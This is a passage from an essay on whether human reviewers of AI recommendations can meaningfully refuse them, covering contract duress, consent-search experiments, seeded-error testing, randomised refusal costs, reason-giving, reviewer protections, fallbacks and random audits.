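Contract law has dealt with forced agreement for much longer. In the United States, the standard summary is section 175 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which lets a person cancel a contract if the other party got their agreement by an improper threat that left them "no reasonable alternative".

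The test for duress is close to this account of coerced approval, because both depend on whether someone applied pressure and whether the person had an acceptable way out. The test doesn't require the victim to have lost the ability to decide. Ferzan cites the British judge Lord Scarman, who described duress as intentional submission by someone who realises they have "no other practical choice".

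The legal test is narrower because the threat must be improper. An employer may often lawfully threaten to dismiss staff who miss a target, so a reviewer who feared dismissal could have had no reasonable alternative and still fail to show duress. The defence also belongs to the person who made the contract under threat. A patient whose treatment stops because an insurer threatened a reviewer made no agreement under duress, so the patient can't use section 175 to cancel the reviewer's approval. The patient would have to rely on the policy, on insurance law or on the rules for automated decisions.

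Duress is more useful to an approver when the deployer tries to hold them to what they signed. For example, an agency might threaten to withhold pay that contractors have already earned unless they sign an agreement to cover any mistakes in the AI-prepared invoices they approve. A contractor who couldn't pay the rent without that money would have a good case for cancelling the agreement. The sub-postmasters made a similar claim of duress over Horizon's disputed figures.

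Section 175 also covers threats by someone outside the contract. The victim can still cancel, unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the threat, and gave something of value or relied materially on the agreement. Suppose an AI vendor signs a contract with a small medical practice whose owner agreed only because a hospital group had made an improper threat. If the vendor knew nothing about the threat and has already installed the system, it can probably enforce the contract. The owner could cancel if the vendor had seen the threatening email.

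## How can one tell whether refusal was possible, and what makes it so?

The legal tests for duress and meaningful human review require someone to decide, often months later, whether a person could have refused. People who judge this by imagining themselves in that person's position greatly underestimate how hard it is to say no. The approval record doesn't help much either, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can approve the same share of cases.

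### Observers underestimate the pressure

American police can search someone without a warrant if that person consents voluntarily, so judges often have to decide whether the person felt free to refuse. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) tested how well outsiders judge this. An experimenter asked 103 students, one at a time, to unlock their phone and hand it over so that the experimenter could take it out of the room to "check for some things". All but three (97%) did so. Of another 100 students who only imagined the request, 28% said they would hand over their phone, and 14% thought a reasonable person would.

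In a second experiment, 90% of students handed over their phones when asked, while only 12% of those who imagined the request said they would. The experimenter told other students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing wouldn't affect their pay, but 83% still complied. With about 50 students in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Among students told about the right, 81% believed they could have refused without penalty, compared with 30% of those who weren't told. But being told didn't make the students who faced the request feel significantly freer to refuse.

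The same researchers report a similar gap in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024). When an experimenter asked to read the search history on people's phones, 92% agreed, but only 27% of those who imagined the request said they would. The gap also appeared when experimenters asked to search bags, when the participants were more representative of the population, and when people could earn money for accurate predictions.

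Real police searches show the same pattern. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 motorists for permission to search, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns offered people a bonus for guessing the share who agreed, the average guess was 65%.

One likely explanation is embarrassment, since refusing someone's request in person suggests that the requester can't be trusted. In earlier research, people complied less often with requests that came by email or flyer. Most approvers respond to requests on a screen, so they may find refusing easier than the students did, at least until a manager asks about it in person.

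These results don't show that the students were coerced. Refusing would have meant a few awkward seconds, so those who knew this had an acceptable alternative. But the experiments do show that an auditor who reads an agency's policy and thinks "I would simply have refused" has learned very little. They also suggest that an on-screen notice saying "you may reject any recommendation" won't achieve much by itself. Reviewers may not believe it. Many Ohio motorists told a researcher that they had consented because they expected the police to search them anyway, and the police did search some who refused.

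### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are bad. The table shows what four invented reviewers might do.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad recommendations stopped | Good recommendations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots 24 bad ones and refuses them | 97.6% | 24 | 0 |
| Refuses 30 at random | 97% | About 1 | About 29 |
| Spots 24 bad ones but dares to refuse only five | 99.5% | 5 | 0 |
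| Spots only five bad ones and refuses them | 99.5% | 5 | 0 |

The careful reviewer approves slightly more often than the one who refuses at random, so a manager who looked only at approval rates might think the random reviewer was stricter. Claude Code users accept more than 90% of permission prompts, a rate that could likewise come from careful or careless users.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, suggests comparing how often a person overrides the system with how often the system is wrong. Someone who never overrides a system that is known to make mistakes isn't reviewing it. This is a good way to catch people who accept everything, but it would miss the random reviewer, who refused 3% of recommendations from a system that is wrong 3% of the time.

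The last two reviewers have identical records, but one is afraid and the other misses the errors. Training might help the reviewer who misses errors, but the frightened one already knows what is wrong.

### Seeded errors

A deployer can test whether reviewers stop bad recommendations by planting some in their queues. The benefits agency, for example, could give each officer a few wrong recommendations, record which ones the officer refuses, and cancel any the officer approves before they take effect. If the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones, the careful reviewer would refuse about 80 in 100 and the random reviewer about three in 100.

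Airports have done this for years. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags, and the system records whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 officers and about 1.2 million projected images.

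They wanted to know how many images it takes to score one officer fairly, given that some images are much harder than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images were hard enough for officers to miss more than a tenth of them. That is adequate for a rough first sorting, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the individual. A standard formula, which fitted their data, gives the reliability of a longer test:

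r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 takes a test of about 170 images, and raising it to 0.9 takes about 390. If the same numbers held for benefit claims and the agency seeded 3% of a 120-claim queue, an officer would see between three and four planted errors a day. The agency would need about 28 working days for a rough score and more than 100 for one reliable enough to justify disciplining anyone. It could assess the whole office much sooner by pooling officers' results.

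Buser and colleagues also checked the scores against nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers' scores on the projected images predicted their results in these tests, which is good evidence that seeded errors can measure real performance. But the seeded cases have to be convincing. In an earlier study, airport officers thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. If the agency planted claims with impossible birth dates, its officers would learn to spot those rather than realistic errors.

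Planting errors takes reviewers' time, though it may keep them alert, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. Each refusal takes the benefits officer 15 minutes to write up, so refusing every planted error would take most of an hour a day. The agency could avoid this by revealing that the error was planted as soon as the officer clicks "refuse", much as the airport system gives immediate feedback. The officer would still have chosen to refuse while expecting to fill in the form.

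The agency also needs to count how many good recommendations each officer refuses, since someone who refused everything would catch every planted error. The airport's data recorded only whether officers caught or missed the projected items. Counting these refusals matters more if scores affect pay or discipline, as they do at some airports, because people then have a reason to refuse whenever they are in doubt.

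The method also works for teams that include AI reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of seeded flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers.

Seeded errors can't show whether a refusal has any effect, because the deployer cancels the planted cases itself. Finding out requires tracking real refusals through to the final decision. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. The agency could take its last 100 refusals, have an independent officer decide each claim again to identify which refusals were justified, and count how many of those led to a different decision. If hardly any did, the refuse button is close to being a pseudo-option.

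### Varying the refusal cost at random

If a planted error gets through, the reviewer may have been afraid to refuse it or may have missed it. One way to learn more is to make refusing easier or harder and see whether people's answers change.

Suppose the agency randomly divides its claims into two groups. Officers must write the usual 15-minute reason to refuse a claim in the first group, but need only click to refuse one in the second. They refuse 4% of the first group and 11% of the second. Because the claims were assigned at random, the written reason probably explains the difference. About 7% of all claims in the first group, or one in 14 of those approved, were then approved because refusing required a written reason. Olsaretti holds that a choice is non-voluntary if it is made because the alternatives are unacceptable. The experiment is a practical way to apply this condition because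 it estimates how many approvals depended on the effort of refusing.

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Officers believe that the click really is free. If they think a manager is still counting their refusals, the experiment measures the effect of the form but not of the manager.
- What happens in one group doesn't affect the other. Free refusals save time, and an officer might use it to refuse more claims in the group that requires the form, which would make the difference too small. Assigning whole officers or whole weeks to each condition reduces this problem, but the experiment then takes longer.
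- No officer refuses a claim only because refusing is costly. Someone might read a file more closely before committing to a 15-minute form, and so find an error. If the form caused refusals in 2% of claims and prevented them in 9%, the difference would still be 7 points.
- Writing the reason doesn't change the officer's mind. An officer who starts to explain a refusal, realises that the recommendation was right and approves it has not given in to the cost.

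The difference could also be partly due to chance. With 1,000 claims in each group, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 9 percentage points, and with 100 in each, from about zero to 14. The true uncertainty would be somewhat greater because claims handled by the same officer aren't independent.

Even a well-run experiment can't show which approvals resulted from the burden of refusing, or whether officers made them against their own judgment. When refusing is burdensome, an officer has less reason to open the file, so some of the extra refusals seen when refusing is easier may involve errors that nobody would have noticed before. The agency could distinguish approvals against an officer's judgment from approvals where the officer missed an error by asking officers for a confidential opinion on each claim before they learn which group it is in.

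A 7-point difference does not prove coercion either, since a tedious form can deter people without leaving them no acceptable alternative. Testing the effect of a more serious penalty is harder, because it would be unethical to threaten a random half of the staff with dismissal. But an insurer that already has a quota could exempt some reviewers from it for randomly chosen weeks and promise in writing that refusals in those weeks would never count against them.

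### Whether the extra refusals are correct

When refusing becomes easier, people may refuse more good recommendations as well as bad ones. In the agency's experiment, making refusal free would add 70 refusals for every 1,000 claims. If 150 of those 1,000 recommendations were wrong, as in the benefits officer's queue, all 70 added refusals could be correct. If only 30 were wrong, at least 40 of the 70 would be mistakes.

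People often override good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which concern about their image made participants follow an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the recommendations were 85% accurate, but the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. Professionals can do badly too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

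The agency should have experienced staff decide a sample of both the refused and the approved claims again, without telling them what the AI recommended or what the officer answered. If they review only the refused claims, the agency will count only one kind of mistake. If most of the extra refusals turn out to be wrong, the agency would have reason to train the officers better or give them more information, but this wouldn't change the finding that the form had determined the outcome of some claims.

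### Asking for reasons

Some remedies are meant to make reviewers think harder. *Think Before You Accept* tested one on 129 students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of which had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion. The other group also had to write a brief reason for each acceptance or rejection.

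Writing reasons cut the acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Students who wrote reasons accepted 86% of sound suggestions, slightly more than the other group's 81%. Answering each suggestion separately seems to have helped much less. In a further group that could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32% of students did so, compared with 31% of those who had to click on each one.

Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five with them, or 22 seconds more per suggestion. At that rate, the benefits officer would need an extra 44 minutes a day.

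Many of the reasons were also shallow. Students often accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some gave the same reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Only 14 of those who rejected the made-up theory questioned whether it was true. An officer who had to write 120 reasons a day would probably develop a few stock phrases, and the benefit might fade.

Half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, far more than most AI systems would produce, and being asked for reasons may have made the students suspicious. They also risked nothing by rejecting a suggestion. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that asking for reasons reduces careless approval, but not that it helps someone who is afraid to refuse.

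Money can also make people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants with money at stake were more likely to override the AI's advice and were right more often. But a bonus made no clear difference when people checked emissions figures, so paying for accuracy doesn't reliably help.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, or designing a task so that people have to think for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which it failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

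*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 48 participants, 30 of them practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students. They classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Half the participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change their own. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but made it less accurate with each set of ten recordings. It was right on 90% of the first ten, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the last.

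Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that answering first helped. The answer-first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so these participants must have abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

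Nobody penalised the participants for disagreeing with the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the system, since their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. But real systems seldom fail so completely. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture, which may have confused people. Doctors who can examine the patient might also hold on to their first opinion more firmly.

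This result weakens the case for asking benefits officers to decide first, though several other experiments still support the practice. Deciding first also leaves a useful record. If an officer first wrote "refuse" and then approved, an auditor could ask why. The officer might have found the AI's explanation convincing, lost confidence, or had no time for the form. A change of mind doesn't prove pressure, but the auditor would know which cases to ask about. Deciding first takes longer, though, and can be wasted effort when the AI is plainly right.

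### Making both answers equally easy

If refusing takes a written reason and accepting takes a click, the deployer can change the system so that both take the same effort. Some evidence from medicine suggests that requiring a reason for only one option changes what people do. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes software that asked clinicians to justify certain antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections. Other clinicians could read the justification in the patient's record, and if the prescriber left it blank, the record would say that no justification was given. Clinicians who cancelled the prescription didn't have to give a reason.

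The pilot trial found no significant effect. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that a larger trial using the same methods reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points. The researchers deliberately required reasons for only one choice because they wanted to steer physicians towards the other. An agency that requires reasons only for refusals may steer its officers towards accepting just as effectively.

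The benefits officer needs 240 minutes to review 120 claims and another 270 to write up 18 refusals, a total of 510 minutes in a 420-minute working day. If the officer instead spent one minute writing a reason for every claim, accepted or refused, the total would be 360 minutes regardless of how many claims were refused. But whoever takes over a refused claim would get an explanation written in one minute instead of 15, and would have to do more of the investigation.

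Neither the antibiotic trials nor the student experiment compared equal effort with unequal effort in reviewing AI decisions. An agency could make that comparison by using the short reason for a random half of its claims and counting the errors that get through in each half.

### Protecting people who refuse

Shorter forms won't help a reviewer who expects to lose their job for refusing. The most direct remedy is for the deployer to drop the penalty, but reviewers may not believe it is gone, especially if they remember a colleague's dismissal. The deployer could publish figures on what happens to people who refuse often, including their pay, promotions, shifts and dismissals. A law could go further and require an employer that dismisses a reviewer soon after a refusal to show it had another reason.

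Such protection makes it harder to remove people who refuse carelessly. To limit this problem, a deployer could protect every good-faith refusal but still act on a pattern of poor judgment if independent checks of both approvals and refusals reveal one. The insurer could then dismiss a reviewer whose refusals were mostly wrong, but not one who refused 12 bad recommendations in the week of the faulty update.

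Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal that meaningful oversight requires clinicians to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. A formal right to override AI would give them the authority but not necessarily the rest. It would have done little for Susan, the nurse who spent a week looking for someone able to change the AI's schedule. It also wouldn't stop jurors from judging a radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right. And clinicians would sometimes use the right to reject good advice, as the bail judges did.

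Stop-work authority lets a worker halt the whole process, not just refuse one case. In industries such as construction, anyone on a site can use it to stop a job that looks unsafe. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide to the law of that name, says that the people overseeing a high-risk system in a hospital must have the authority and technical means to deactivate it if necessary.

Letting any reviewer stop the system would be useful after a faulty update, which affects many cases at once. Suppose the insurer has ten reviewers, each with 100 recommendations a week, and the update makes 120 of the 1,000 wrong. If one reviewer notices the pattern and stops the system, none of the remaining errors gets through, including those that colleagues would have missed or been afraid to refuse. But a false alarm in a normal week would hold up about 970 good recommendations. The insurer could shorten the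 delay by having a second person review each stop within an hour. It would also have to avoid punishing honest false alarms, or reviewers would soon stop raising alarms at all.

The case for these protections rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. It is a strong case, because a reviewer who fears dismissal can't be expected to refuse freely, but it doesn't establish how much difference a particular protection makes. A deployer could find out by introducing the protection for randomly chosen teams first and comparing how many seeded errors each team stops. The phone experiments give some reason to expect that a formal right will have less effect than its drafters hope.

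### Paying for a fallback

A protected reviewer still needs somewhere to send a refused case. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes how this could work for software that reads prostate scans. The system automatically sends uncertain scans to manual review, and users can override its decisions and pass other cases to a radiologist, for example if an image is poor.

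The main cost is staff. The benefits agency has three people and needs 18 to handle 180 refusals a day. It can budget better from the number of errors that independent checks find than from past refusals, provided it adds an allowance for good recommendations that officers refuse by mistake.

The agency can test the fallback before a crisis by switching off the AI system for part of a day and seeing whether staff can still decide claims, though this would slow that day's work. It could also report how long a refused claim waits for a decision compared with an approved one. If the wait is two days instead of five months, an officer no longer has to choose between a low award and no award. To learn whether a shorter wait changes what officers do, the agency could fully fund the fallback in some offices before others and compare their refusals.

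### Asking for fewer approvals

Most of these remedies take time or money for every case, so deployers may do better to ask for fewer approvals and make each one meaningful. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this both ineffective and frustrating.

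The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the scholar Price's proposal to test medical AI systems with minimal clinician oversight before they go on the market, and then have experts check random samples of their work. Price thinks this would make care less dependent on overextended clinicians.

Random checks are good at revealing changes in a system that individual reviewers tend to miss, as most participants in the heart study did. If an agency carefully checked 100 of every 1,000 decisions, it would find about three errors at an error rate of 3%, and about 12 after an update that raised the rate to 12%. Gaube and colleagues call this monitoring across many cases "systemic oversight" and treat it as a separate layer from correcting individual outputs.

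But the agency would leave about 27 of the 30 errors in place, whereas the careful reviewer of all 1,000 recommendations would leave six. A frightened reviewer who refused only five would leave 25, hardly better than the random check, after doing ten times as many reviews. Random checks therefore make most sense where full review isn't working and mistakes are easy to reverse, as with small changes to an award. They are much less suitable for decisions about ending a patient's treatment, because the patient may be harmed before anyone looks at the sample.
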